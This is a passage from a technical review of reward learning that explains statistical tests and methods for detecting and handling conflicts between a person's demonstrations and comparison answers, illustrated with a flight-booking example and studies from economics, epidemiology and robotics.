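A score of −0.75 is worse than guessing, and can mean either that the demonstration reward contradicts the answers or that it is overconfident. Such a score normally occurs only when the learner skips the second step, fitting b, and keeps the scale it used for the demonstrations, because a fitted b can always fall to zero and reduce the predictions to coin flips. Suppose one reward favours the chosen option in 70% of pairs and another in only 45%, and the two options always differ by 2.1 units under the first reward and 0.5 units under the second. With b at 1, both rewards score −0.75. The best-fitting b is 0.4 for the first and −0.4 for the second. The positive value means that the first reward was usually right but overconfident, and using the fitted b raises its score to −0.61. The negative value means that Alice tends to choose the option with the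 lower demonstration reward. With 1,000 answers, a rate of 45% is about three standard errors below one half, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A poor score can also come from too little data, since a reward trained on five bookings will predict almost anything badly. Retraining with more bookings helps to separate the two explanations. If the score climbs towards −0.45 as bookings are added, the cause was too little data, but if it levels off at −0.65, the cause is something else.

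Running the test in both directions can reveal gaps in coverage. Suppose Alice's bookings depend on price, duration and airline, but the comparison screen doesn't show airlines. The demonstration reward may predict her answers well, while the comparison reward predicts her bookings poorly because it has no information about airlines. This gap in the comparison data doesn't show that the two sources conflict. The baseline also changes when predicting bookings, because a random pick among four flights scores ln 0.25, or −1.39 per booking.

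The questions need variety because, with only one kind of choice, a scale factor b can absorb any difference between the two records except a change of sign. In the ensemble example, Alice chose the fast flight in 27 of 35 answers but in only 18 of 47 bookings. The margin from her bookings, used unchanged, scores −0.85 on her answers, compared with −0.54 for the margin fitted to the answers themselves (neither figure is held out, since the record is so small). The best-fitting b is about −2.5, so her bookings and answers clearly contradict each other. But if she had taken the fast flight in 29 of the 47 bookings, a b of about 2.5 would have made the two records fit perfectly.

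### The Swait-Louviere test

Economists have long used a formal version of this test. They call people's actual choices revealed preferences and their answers about hypothetical options stated preferences. These correspond roughly to demonstrations and comparisons, although a revealed preference is usually a single choice from a known list, without the step-by-step control of a robot demonstration. Economists usually model both with a logit, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue* (Bradley and Daly, 1994) describes how to analyse different types of data together while allowing each its own amount of unexplained variation. Swait and Louviere (1993) published a test of whether two logit models differ in anything besides the amount of unexplained variation.

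The test compares two ways of fitting the data. One fits a separate model to each source. The other fits a joint model, in which both sources share the same weights and a relative scale λ multiplies the weights for one of them. The separate models always fit at least as well, because they have more freedom. The question is whether they fit better by more than chance would produce:

statistic = 2 × (L_D + L_C − L_joint)

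L_D and L_C are the total log-likelihoods of the separate models for demonstrations and comparisons, and L_joint is the total for the joint model. If the joint model is correct and there is plenty of data, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to how many fewer parameters the joint model has than the two separate models combined.

With K features, the two separate models have K weights each, or 2K parameters in total. Neither needs a separate scale parameter, because only the product of β and the weights affects the probabilities. The joint model has K shared weights plus λ, or K + 1 parameters, so the difference is K − 1. Any weights that the joint model leaves separate add equally to both counts, so they don't change the difference.

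For example, suppose the features are price, duration and number of stops. The separate log-likelihoods are −112.4 for the bookings and −83.1 for the answers, and the joint log-likelihood is −203.3. The statistic is therefore 15.6 with 2 degrees of freedom. If one reward explained both kinds of feedback, a value this large would occur about once in 2,400 cases. The test can't be run on Alice's two records of fast and cheap flights, because the model there has only one weight and b absorbs the whole difference, as above, leaving no degrees of freedom.

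If the test does not reject shared weights, a second test compares the joint model with a stricter one that fixes λ at 1. The stricter model has one fewer parameter, so the second test has one degree of freedom. Both tests require λ to be positive, because otherwise a person whose answers were the exact reverse of their bookings would pass with a negative λ.

Counting parameters works for a short list of features but not for a neural network, whose many thousands of weights are largely redundant. The researcher can then use simulation instead of the chi-squared distribution. The fitted joint model is used to generate artificial demonstrations and comparisons, the separate and joint models are refitted to them, and the process is repeated a few hundred times. If few of the artificial datasets produce a statistic as large as the real one, a single reward explains both sources poorly.

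### Recreation trips in Alberta and Iowa

*Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Methods for Valuing Environmental Amenities* (Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams, 1992) applied this approach to lakes and rivers in southwestern Alberta. In the survey, 413 people completed 16 questions, each asking them to choose between a site with standing water, a site with running water, and no water-based outing. The same sample had reported their actual trips in August 1991, which gave 730 usable trips to 24 sites. The trips resemble demonstrations and the survey choices resemble comparisons, so this is close to a test of one against the other, with both kinds of data coming from people rather than simulations.

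The separate models gave very different values for a plan to change river flows and add a reservoir. For residents of one zone, the plan was worth $0.46 per trip under the model of their behaviour and $4.29 under the model of their stated choices. But when the scale could differ between the two sources, the test did not reject equal weights (chi-squared = 0.003, 2 degrees of freedom). It did reject equal scales (chi-squared = 294.83, 1 degree of freedom). Adamowicz and colleagues concluded that the underlying preferences were similar and that the sources differed mainly in noise.

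The published weights show how noise alone can produce such a large gap in value. The joint model's weights are about 4.2 times the survey model's for nearly every feature, so the two models imply almost the same trade-offs, but people's choices are far more consistent in the joint model. If one site is ahead of another by one unit of reward and the plan improves the second by half a unit, the chance to choose between them becomes worth 0.16 units more at a scale of 1. At a scale of 4.2, the gain is only 0.02, because people almost always visit the better site anyway. A joint model's value need not fall between the two separate estimates. In the zone above it was $0.21, lower than both, and the same was true in 17 of the 25 zones.

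The constant ratio also suggests that the survey, with up to 6,608 answers, determined most of the joint model's trade-offs, while the 730 trips mainly set its scale. That weakens the claim that one set of preferences explains both records equally well.

The evidence for equal weights is weaker. Two degrees of freedom imply three shared weights by the count above, but the survey model has more than 20, and Adamowicz and colleagues do not say which ones they tested. The test cannot detect differences in the weights it leaves out. As printed, the trip model implies that people prefer sites without swimming areas, while the survey model implies the opposite. Either the table has a coding error or the test did not include that weight. The chi-squared of 0.003 is also surprisingly small, since a value that low would occur only about once in 670 tests even if the weights were exactly equal. Another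 comparison in the same paper found looser agreement. Within each zone, the log of the survey model's predictions explained between 30% and 59% of the variation in the log of the trip model's predictions.

Even a well-designed test can miss a large difference if the estimates are uncertain. Suppose we estimate from Alice's answers that she values an hour at $9 (standard error $3), and from her bookings that she values it at $4 (standard error $2). The $5 gap is only 1.4 times the combined standard error of $3.60. A test at the usual 5% level would therefore not reject equality, even though one estimate is more than double the other.

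Other studies reached mixed results. *Cross-task validity comparisons of stated preference choice models* (Louviere, Fox and Moore, 1993) found that models built from several measures of preference gave equivalent effects for each feature after rescaling. Those measures included stated purchases and a purchase experiment, so the study is closely related to the question but does not compare people's everyday behaviour with their answers.

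Azevedo, Herriges and Kling (2000), in *Ask a Hypothetical Question, Get a Valuable Answer?*, found a difference that scale could not explain. They studied 278 households in a wetland region of Iowa, which had made an average of 8.2 trips in the past year. Asked how many trips they would have made if each had cost more, by $27 on average, the households gave an average answer of 2.7. These hypothetical answers are predictions of behaviour rather than choices between two options, so this study too only approximates a test of demonstrations against comparisons.

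The separate models had a log-likelihood of −1,114.37, and the joint model with shared weights and free variances had −1,127.50, so the test statistic is 26.3. The test has 4 degrees of freedom, one for each shared parameter, instead of the 3 the earlier formula would give, because this model predicts a number of trips. Each source's noise can therefore be measured in trips, and the sources can be compared without a shared scale. A statistic at least this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000. Also requiring equal variances lowered the log-likelihood by only 0.06, so a difference in noise does not explain the joint model's worse fit. The estimated value of access to the wetlands was about $100 from actual trips and $265 from hypothetical ones.

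Azevedo and colleagues then tried to find the faulty source by testing whether people ignore their budgets when they answer hypothetical questions, or whether researchers miscalculate what real trips cost. Neither explanation fully explained the difference. They point out that a failed consistency test cannot show which source to trust. Researchers who already trust one source, whether behaviour or surveys, will take the failure as evidence against the other. Someone who thinks each source corrects the other's weaknesses will expect the test to fail and may pool the data anyway. Similarly, a learner that finds a conflict between Alice's bookings and her answers needs other evidence before it can attribute the conflict to either one.

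### Splitting a shared weight in two

Unlike the Swait-Louviere test, which gives one result for the whole set of weights, a Bayesian check can examine a particular weight. It starts from the posterior, the probability distribution describing a learner's belief about a quantity after seeing the data.

Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, describe how to split a quantity that several sources share. They make two copies of it and let each copy learn from a different group of sources. They then draw a value from each posterior, subtract one from the other to get a difference δ, and repeat this many times. If the posterior of δ has one peak and is symmetric, the conflict p-value is

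c = 2 × min[P(δ > 0), P(δ < 0)]

A small c means the two groups of sources are unlikely to describe the same value. If Alice's answers and bookings give bell-curve posteriors with the same margins and spreads as the earlier ensembles, c is about 0.0007, which is consistent with the ratio of 3.4. The Bayesian version takes its spreads from the posteriors instead of an ensemble. It can also handle lopsided posteriors, though this requires more care.

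Each copy should start from a weak prior, because a strong prior shared by both will make their estimates more similar and hide a conflict. The copies also need a common scale. One option is to compare ratios of weights, such as how many dollars an hour is worth. K weights give K − 1 independent ratios, the same as the number of degrees of freedom in the Swait-Louviere test.

For several quantities at once, Presanis and colleagues use

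Δ = E(δ)ᵀ · Cov(δ)⁻¹ · E(δ)

E(δ) is the vector of mean differences, and Cov(δ) contains their variances and covariances. If the posterior is approximately normal, Δ can be compared with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each quantity.

Checking the weights together can reveal a conflict that separate checks miss. Suppose the cheaper flight is always the slower one. Raising the weights on price and duration together then barely changes the predictions, so errors in the two weights tend to move together. Suppose these errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the two sources differ by 1.5 spreads on each weight, in opposite directions. Each difference alone has a p-value of about 0.13. But Δ is 22.5, and a value that large would occur by chance about once in 77,000 cases, because errors that usually move together rarely produce opposite gaps of that size.

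The paper's applications concern disease, not rewards. One combined 12 sources to estimate how common HIV was among women in prenatal clinics. The check found that the rest of the model conflicted with two of the sources, a study of the share of women who injected drugs and a study of HIV among those women. Another application compared two sets of evidence about the number of people with symptoms in the 2009 influenza pandemic. The p-values were below 0.1 for children, but the check found no conflict for adults because one set of evidence was too uncertain to reveal one. The check can therefore miss a conflict when a source provides little information.

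The influenza study also found that conflicting sources do not always make a model fit badly. The combined model accommodated the conflict with an implausibly low estimate of the share of infections with symptoms. A reward learner could similarly lower its estimate of β for one source until almost any feedback from that source looked like noise. Anyone who fits a joint reward should therefore check whether the estimated β values are plausible.

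Testing every weight makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent weights and no conflict, testing each at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) adjusts the estimates of conflict for the number of tests. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) points out that splitting a quantity can locate a conflict but does not use statistics that could better describe the kind of conflict. Presanis and colleagues treat the check as a diagnostic that shows where to look next.

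### False alarms from a wrong model of comparisons

All these tests assume that the learner knows how people answer comparison questions. Learners usually apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the total reward in each clip (the summed-reward model). Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how well the agent acted. Their measure is regret, applied here to a short segment of behaviour instead of a whole policy. When actions have predictable results, it is

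regret(segment) = V(start) − [reward in the segment + V(end)]

V is the total reward that the best behaviour would collect from a given situation onwards. A segment with no mistakes has zero regret. The probability of preferring one segment to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with negative regret in place of total reward.

For example, an agent might lose one unit of reward for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it starts from the same place and takes two steps directly away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. The first clip has zero regret, but the second has a regret of 4 because the agent has used two steps and will need two more to get back to where it started. With β at 1, the regret model gives the first clip a 98% chance.

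Suppose a person demonstrates the shortest route and prefers clips that head for the goal. The same reward explains both, and a learner recovers it correctly from the demonstrations. On pairs like this one, that reward scores −0.693 under the summed-reward model, the same as a coin flip, and about −0.02 under the regret model. With the summed-reward model, the held-out test would make the demonstrations look useless for predicting the comparisons, even though the person has been consistent.

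Training a separate comparison reward with the summed-reward model does not solve the problem. The learned reward would be 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away, since those values reproduce the person's answers. It differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, with V as the potential, so the two rewards have the same optimal policies. But shaping changes the total over a short clip by the difference in potential between the clip's end and its start, so a test based on short clips can still find a large conflict between the two rewards.

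The wrong model can also make a correct reward appear to contradict the answers. Knox and colleagues compare a clip of a car speeding towards a wall with one of a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before the crash, but most people would probably prefer the second. With enough pairs like this, the best-fitting b would fall below zero.

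A test can also miss real conflicts, for a related reason. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the summed-reward model's predictions stay the same. But changing the reward in the example from −1 to +1 per step would make the agent avoid the goal to keep collecting reward. If the demonstration reward were −1 and the comparison reward +1, a test on clips of equal length would find no difference between them, even though they lead to opposite behaviour.

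Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a simulated delivery task and found that the regret model predicted them better than the summed-reward model did and led to policies that better matched people's preferences. Their result makes this kind of false alarm a practical concern for systems that use the summed-reward model, although they did not test comparisons against demonstrations. The regret model can also fail, because it assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in tasks they do not understand well.

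A researcher who finds a conflict can score the demonstration reward again under the regret model. If the conflict disappears, the first model of comparisons probably caused it. The researcher can also ask people to compare complete attempts at the task that start in the same situation. Knox and colleagues show that the two models make the same predictions for these comparisons when actions have predictable results. This avoids false alarms caused by using the wrong model, but people have to watch longer clips.

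## Lowering confidence in feedback the model cannot explain, and discarding it

When no single reward explains all of a person's feedback, the simplest response is to trust some of it less or, at the extreme, ignore it. In the models used so far, trusting feedback less means giving it a lower β. The learner can estimate β from the feedback.

### Estimating the reward and β together

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, did this for a robot arm. The robot scores each path by a few features, such as speed and distance from the table, and each candidate reward is a set of weights on those features, written θ. The robot holds a joint belief about θ and β, and updates it after a demonstration x:

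P(θ, β given x) ∝ P(θ, β) × exp(β·R_θ(x)) / [sum over x' of exp(β·R_θ(x'))]

R_θ(x) is the total reward of x under the weights θ. (The paper uses costs instead of rewards, which only reverses the signs.) The alternatives x' are all the paths the person could have demonstrated, which the robot approximates with 1,500 sampled paths. Only the product of β and θ affects these probabilities, so θ must have a length of 1 for the size of β to be meaningful.

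For a given θ, the best-fitting β depends on how the demonstration compares with the sampled alternatives. If the demonstration has a higher reward than all of them, β rises to its maximum allowed value. If its reward is no better than their average, the best-fitting β is zero, because random choice explains the demonstration at least as well as any preference for reward. When a demonstration looks poor under every set of weights, the belief moves to low values of β for every set.

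A low β also makes the robot learn less about the reward from a demonstration. Suppose two rewards start out equally plausible, and the person had only one alternative to the path they demonstrated. The demonstration scores one unit higher than the alternative under the first reward and one unit lower under the second. With β at 5, the probability of the first reward rises from 50% to 99.3%. With β at 0.1, it rises to only 52.5%, and with β at zero it stays at 50%, so the robot keeps its prior.

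Bobu and colleagues also define a flag, which the robot raises when

for every θ, the most probable β given θ is below ε

where ε is a threshold fixed in advance. They suggest two uses for it. A robot that shares a task with a person, such as carrying an object together, could stop and ask what the person meant. A robot that is doing its own task near someone could ignore a push it cannot explain and carry on.

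### Moving a cup

To test the method on demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, passing a laptop. The robot's model included three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table, and distance from the laptop. It covered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to a confident belief in the right weights. The most probable β was 100 for one good demonstration but about 1 for all 12 together, because two people had passed too close to the laptop. The robot still identified the right weights from the combined demonstrations.

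The researchers then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. As designed, the method spread the belief almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

The result changed when the person was in a different position, although the arm's start and end points stayed the same. Some people's paths around their bodies also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot concluded from one of these paths, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. Other people's paths ignored the laptop, and those demonstrations gave a low β. With all 12 demonstrations combined, β was lower than when people were actually avoiding the laptop, although the laptop was still slightly favored. Alice's cheap flights from the nearby airport would mislead a learner in the same way. They fit a preference for low prices perfectly, so the learner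 would assign a high β and not raise the flag.

The method can also produce low confidence when the robot has the right feature. Asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually. The robot's formula adds up the distance at every point on the path, so the best path drops straight to the table and stays there. A single demonstration therefore produced low confidence, though all 12 demonstrations together led to the right weights.

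These cases illustrate two limits that Bobu and colleagues acknowledge. The robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially when it considers many possible rewards and one of them nearly fits. A low β also doesn't show whether the robot lacks a feature or has a wrong model of how people choose. More varied demonstrations help with the first problem, because a wrong reward is less likely to fit all of them.

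### Corrections during the task

The larger experiment used physical corrections, in which a person pushes the moving arm. The robot had to respond almost immediately, so Bobu and colleagues replaced the joint update with an approximation. After each push, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the real push was much harder than that, much of the person's effort went into something the robot does not represent, and the robot's estimate of β is low. For example, someone who tilts the cup upright may also move it slightly towards the table, but pushing straight down would have moved it that far with less effort.

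The robot then changes its weights by

θ_new = θ_old − α · p · [Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)]

Here θ is the vector of cost weights, Φ lists a path's feature totals, α is the step size, and p is the estimated probability that the known features explain the push. This is the ordinary update from earlier work when p is 1, and the robot learns nothing from the push when p is 0.

To calibrate p, the researchers recorded single pushes from 12 more people who had been told which feature to correct. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot's model included that feature (p-value 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a feature missing from the model still noticeably changed the features in it, so a robot that learned from every push would have changed weights the person did not want to change.

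In the main study, another 12 people each used two versions of the robot in random order, without knowing how either worked. One version estimated β and the other held it fixed. In two of the four tasks, the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot knew the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers showed participants the path to teach, so the true reward was known.

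When the feature was missing, estimating β gave significantly lower regret, measured as the difference in features between the robot's path and the ideal one (p = 0.001). The weights also moved less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot knew the feature, neither measure differed significantly (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.16), although 12 people are too few to rule out a modest adverse effect. Participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β. The published p-value is 0.0046, but the printed F statistic and degrees of freedom imply about 0.02. Participants' ratings of whether the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly.

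Estimating β therefore protected what the robot had already learned, but it could not help the robot learn a missing feature. The study also tested only the second use of the flag, in a gradual form, because the robot never asked anyone a question. These experiments tested whether a robot can recognise feedback that its features cannot explain. They did not use comparisons or set one source of feedback against another.

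### One β for each source

A conflict between demonstrations and comparisons is a different problem, because each source may fit some reward well on its own. For example, Alice chose the fast flight in 27 of 35 answers but in only 18 of 47 bookings. With one feature and weights of length 1, there are two possible rewards: she prefers fast flights or she prefers cheap ones. Fitted separately, her answers give the first reward with β = 1.2, and her bookings give the second with β = 0.5. Neither β is close to zero, so checking each source separately would probably not flag either one.

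Now suppose the learner must find one reward for both records but can give each its own β, which cannot be negative.

| Reward | Best β for answers | Best β for bookings | Relative likelihood | With ten times the bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers fast flights | 1.2 | 0 | 63 | 1 |
| Prefers cheap flights | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1,900 |

Whichever reward the learner chooses, it has to treat one source as random. From the original records, it would infer that Alice likes fast flights and books carelessly. If there were ten times as many bookings in the same proportions, it would infer that she likes cheap flights and answers carelessly. The inference would change because the bookings would now outweigh the answers, even though neither source had become more accurate.

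A fall in β therefore shows that a source does not fit the shared reward, but that source may be the correct one. Comparing β in the separate fits with β in the joint fit distinguishes this misfit from noise. If Alice's bookings were just noisy, their β would be low in both fits. A drop from 0.5 to 0 means the bookings follow a pattern that the shared reward cannot reproduce. Short records can produce such a drop by chance, so the tests in the previous section are still needed.

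The flag could also be extended to two sources by raising it when every candidate reward leaves at least one source with a β below ε. In Alice's case, this rule would raise the flag at any ε between 0 and 0.5. A learner could then compare the separate fits to tell conflict from a source that is merely noisy. Bobu and colleagues did not test this version.

Using one β for both sources is the same as pooling Alice's records. It gives the weak preference for fast flights found earlier, with β at 0.2, so it lowers confidence in whichever source was right.

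### Mistakes that raise confidence

The flag depends on feedback looking random when the learner's assumptions are wrong. Feedback often doesn't look random when the learner is wrong about which options the person could have chosen, a mistake studied in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020). In the paper's example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

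The researchers simulated demonstrations on four grids containing lava and a goal, with 24 cases in which the robot's list of options was too short and 24 in which it was too long. They compared the robot's belief with the belief it would have reached from the correct list. When the best option was on both lists, a list that was too short tended to raise the robot's confidence, and one that was too long tended to lower it. This is surprising, because a person who passes over more options normally reveals more about what they want. But swapping the robot's list with the correct one turns one mistake into the other and exactly reverses the effect, so one of the two mistakes must raise confidence, whichever direction the effect takes.

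The worst results came when the two lists only partly overlapped and the best option was missing from the person's list. The average regret was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list contained everything on the person's list plus the best option. The largest loss was 24.7. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so most errors did no harm and a few did a lot of harm. In the worst cases, the person's choice was the worst option on the robot's list, and the robot learned the opposite of the true reward.

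A version with flights shows why a low-β flag would miss this. Suppose Alice cares only about price, but the booking site shows her only two flights, at $9 and $12, and she takes the cheaper one. Her assistant believes she saw the original four flights, which cost $1, $2, $6 and $9. It sees her take the $9 flight, the most expensive and fastest of the four, which is the best choice for someone who cares only about speed. The best-fitting β is therefore the highest value allowed, and more bookings of this kind would make the assistant more certain.

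Freedman and colleagues held β fixed, used only simulated demonstrations, and did not test a flag. But they point out an easy case, in which the person chooses something that is not on the robot's list. They say the robot can then immediately detect that its assumptions are wrong and should fall back on a safe policy.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) also gives evidence that ignoring feedback can be better than misreading it. The paper simulates people with biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. When the learner treated these people as merely noisy, with β fixed at 10, its belief about the reward could end up worse than its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person walked to a small nearby reward because they did not look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The learner inferred that the larger reward could not be worth much more.

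In the same study, biased behaviour was often more informative than rational behaviour when the learner's model accounted for the bias. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all of them, so observing that driver removed almost none of the learner's uncertainty about the reward. Observing a driver who planned only three steps ahead removed about half of it. Even a roughly correct model of the bias usually did better than treating the bias as noise. A learner that discards a source because β is low therefore also loses any information that a better model of the person could have extracted from it.

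### Filters for doubtful comparisons

A learner can also assess comparisons one at a time. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used filter of this kind. The learner keeps, drops or reverses each recorded answer depending on how probable its current reward model makes that answer. It measures this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a definite answer equals −ln(probability of that answer).

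RIME bases its cutoff for keeping an answer on the probability the model gives correct answers. If that probability is always at least 0.61, a wrong answer can have a probability of at most 0.39, so any answer below 0.39 is suspect. RIME estimates this limit from the worst-fitting answer it trusted in the previous round, then adds a tolerance that starts at three standard deviations of the divergences and shrinks to one. It reverses an answer whose divergence exceeds 3 ln 10, meaning the model gave it a probability below one in a thousand.

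The argument depends on the model already being right about the clean answers. Early in training it isn't, and if it drops a clean answer by mistake, that answer can no longer correct it. Cheng and colleagues therefore begin by training the reward model to favour unfamiliar situations, which gives it a better starting point than random weights.

RIME was tested on six simulated robot tasks, with between 10% and 30% of the answers reversed at random. Averaged over the error rates, it pressed a button successfully 86% of the time, compared with 50% for PEBBLE, the algorithm it builds on. It scored 838 against PEBBLE's 692 on a walking task, but did no better on a running task (602 against 605). With 30% errors on the button task, removing the cutoff for keeping answers reduced success from 80% to 35%, and removing the reversal step reduced it to 51%. The results varied a lot between runs.

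Later methods follow the same idea. *TREND* (2025) trains three reward models that teach one another, and adding a single expert demonstration improved success further. However, the simulated answers came from the task's true reward with errors added, so they had the same goal as the demonstration. *PLC-DPO* (2026) corrects doubtful labels while training language models on comparisons. With 20% of the labels reversed, its estimated chance of a reversal averaged 0.47 for the reversed pairs and 0.20 for the others. A random reversed pair would have a higher estimate than a random unreversed pair 73% of the time. These estimates are useful for adjusting weights, but they leave many mistakes when used to decide about individual pairs.

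These methods treat disagreement with the model as error, which is a doubtful assumption when people give the answers. Cheng and colleagues asked five students without robotics experience to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward written by experts, yet the robot learned consecutive backflips from 100 answers using RIME. Some of those disagreements may have been real differences of opinion about what a good backflip looks like.

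*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports an even higher rate. In two datasets of a simulated robot hand, people's comparisons contradicted the reference reward on 60% and 55% of pairs. The paper attributes this to noise, but random answers would contradict the reward only half the time. With a few hundred pairs, a rate of 60% would suggest that people were consistently judging something else. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a reversed label depend on the content of the pair, which is more realistic than random reversals. It still assumes that reversals usually come from outside causes, such as distraction or tampering, so it makes little allowance for someone whose answers differ from the rest of the data because they want something different.

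In a real conflict, disagreements would be concentrated in certain kinds of case. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on errors concentrated in this way. On a running task with 40% errors, RIME scored 309 when the errors were random but only 2 when they fell on pairs that the learned reward rated almost equal. With 10% errors, concentrated errors led to lower scores than random ones 83% of the time across three locomotion tasks. Methods without a filter often did better than RIME, which failed to come first in 94% of comparisons on the running task, 63% on a walking task and 56% on a four-legged one.

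However, concentrated errors can do less damage than random ones. A vision-language model that judged images of a balancing pole gave the wrong answer 46% of the time, but an agent trained on its answers scored −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained with random errors at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were about nearly identical images, where a wrong answer does little damage. Li and colleagues use the agent's final score to infer how hard the errors are to detect, so their results do not show directly which answers RIME dropped. All the errors in these tests were in comparisons, with no demonstrations to contradict them.

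### What filtering does to contested cases

A learner with both sources could use the demonstration reward as the filter and keep only the comparisons that agree with it. Suppose that the demonstration reward ranks 20% of pairs the wrong way round. The comparisons are right on 90% of pairs, whether or not the demonstrations mislead. For 1,000 pairs, the filter would do this:

| Pairs | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
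|---|---|---|
| Demonstration reward is right (800) | 720 kept | 80 discarded |
| Demonstration reward is wrong (200) | 180 discarded | 20 kept |

The learner keeps 740 answers, of which 720 are correct, so accuracy rises from 90% to 97.3%. But every answer it keeps from the 200 misleading pairs is wrong, even though 90% of the answers for those pairs were correct before filtering. More than two thirds of the discarded answers were correct.

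The harm depends on where the misleading pairs are. If they are scattered among similar pairs, the correct answers around them will outweigh 20 wrong ones. But suppose all 200 involve overnight flights, which Alice books because her employer insists on them, although she would rather travel by day. Every answer about these flights left in the filtered data then records a preference for flying overnight. A reward trained on this data will repeat the mistake with high confidence, and testing it on other filtered answers will not reveal the problem, because the filter has removed every answer that contradicts the mistake.

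Reversing the doubtful answers is even worse, because it corrects the 80 wrong answers in the first row but makes the 180 correct ones in the second wrong, so accuracy falls to 80%. Every answer then matches the demonstration reward, so the comparisons add no information. Giving the comparisons a fixed lower weight would at least keep the 180 correct answers in the data.

The same thing can happen without demonstrations if a model filters comparisons by its own predictions. An early mistake about overnight flights would lead it to drop the answers that could correct that mistake. *PLC-DPO* reduces this risk by making few corrections at the start. The first fifth of training accounts for only 1.9% of the total correction weight. Lengthening the initial period of ordinary training from 7% to 30% raised the average score on three benchmarks from 71.0 to 73.6, although the method barely improved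 at detecting reversed labels.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) measures both coverage, the share of examples that a confidence filter keeps, and the accuracy of the labels it assigns to them. The researchers could check accuracy because they had reversed the labels themselves. In the flight example, overall coverage is 74% and accuracy is 97.3%, but the filter keeps 90% of the answers about daytime flights and only 10% of those about overnight flights. This problem appears only when coverage is broken down by kind of flight, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

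A 90% discard rate for one kind of flight is strong evidence that the two sources disagree there, but it does not show which one is wrong. The filter would also discard 90% of Alice's answers about overnight flights if her bookings were right and 90% of those answers were wrong, and then every answer it kept would be correct.

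## Widening the belief about the reward instead of choosing a source

Lowering β for one source, or discarding its feedback, amounts to deciding that the other source is right, often without evidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the learner should leave open which source is right. If it confidently infers from Alice's words that she wants avocado toast and from her behaviour that she wants cake, at least one of the inferences is wrong. The learner then has reason to doubt both, so its belief about the reward should be broader than either inference alone would give.

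### How multiplying hides a conflict

Multiplying the likelihoods does the opposite. Suppose Alice's comparison answers imply that an hour is worth $12 to her, while her bookings imply $4. Each estimate is a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a standard deviation of $1. The product of two Gaussians is another Gaussian, with mean m and standard deviation s:

m = (m_C/s_C² + m_D/s_D²) / (1/s_C² + 1/s_D²)

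s² = 1 / (1/s_C² + 1/s_D²)

Here m_C and m_D are the estimates from the comparisons and the demonstrations, and s_C and s_D are their standard deviations. For Alice, the mean is $8 and the standard deviation is $0.71. The learner would be 95% sure that an hour is worth between $6.61 and $9.39 to her, though the probability of that range was below 0.5% under each source alone.

The formula for s does not include the gap between the estimates. Estimates of $7.50 and $8.50 would produce the same belief as estimates of $4 and $12, although the belief would be sensible for the closer pair. The gap does affect the product's total before the learner rescales it to 1. With estimates of $4 and $12, that total is about nine million times smaller than if the two estimates had been equal. Rescaling discards the total, which is the only sign of the conflict.

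Narrowing is correct when both sources describe the same reward accurately. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either one alone if each resolves some ambiguity the other leaves. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* also treats demonstrations and comparisons as constraints on one true reward. But Alice booked the $1 flight and answered in favour of the $9 flight, and narrowing to rewards that fit both would leave only the implausible ones seen earlier, under which she either likes paying more and flying longer or cares about neither.

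### Wider beliefs in statistics and sensor fusion

*Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews 50 years of statistical work on the same problem, where sources suggest quite different plausible values for the same quantity. The remedy it reviews is to replace Gaussians with heavy-tailed distributions, which fall off slowly and so allow for very large errors. As the conflict grows, such a model can reject some sources entirely.

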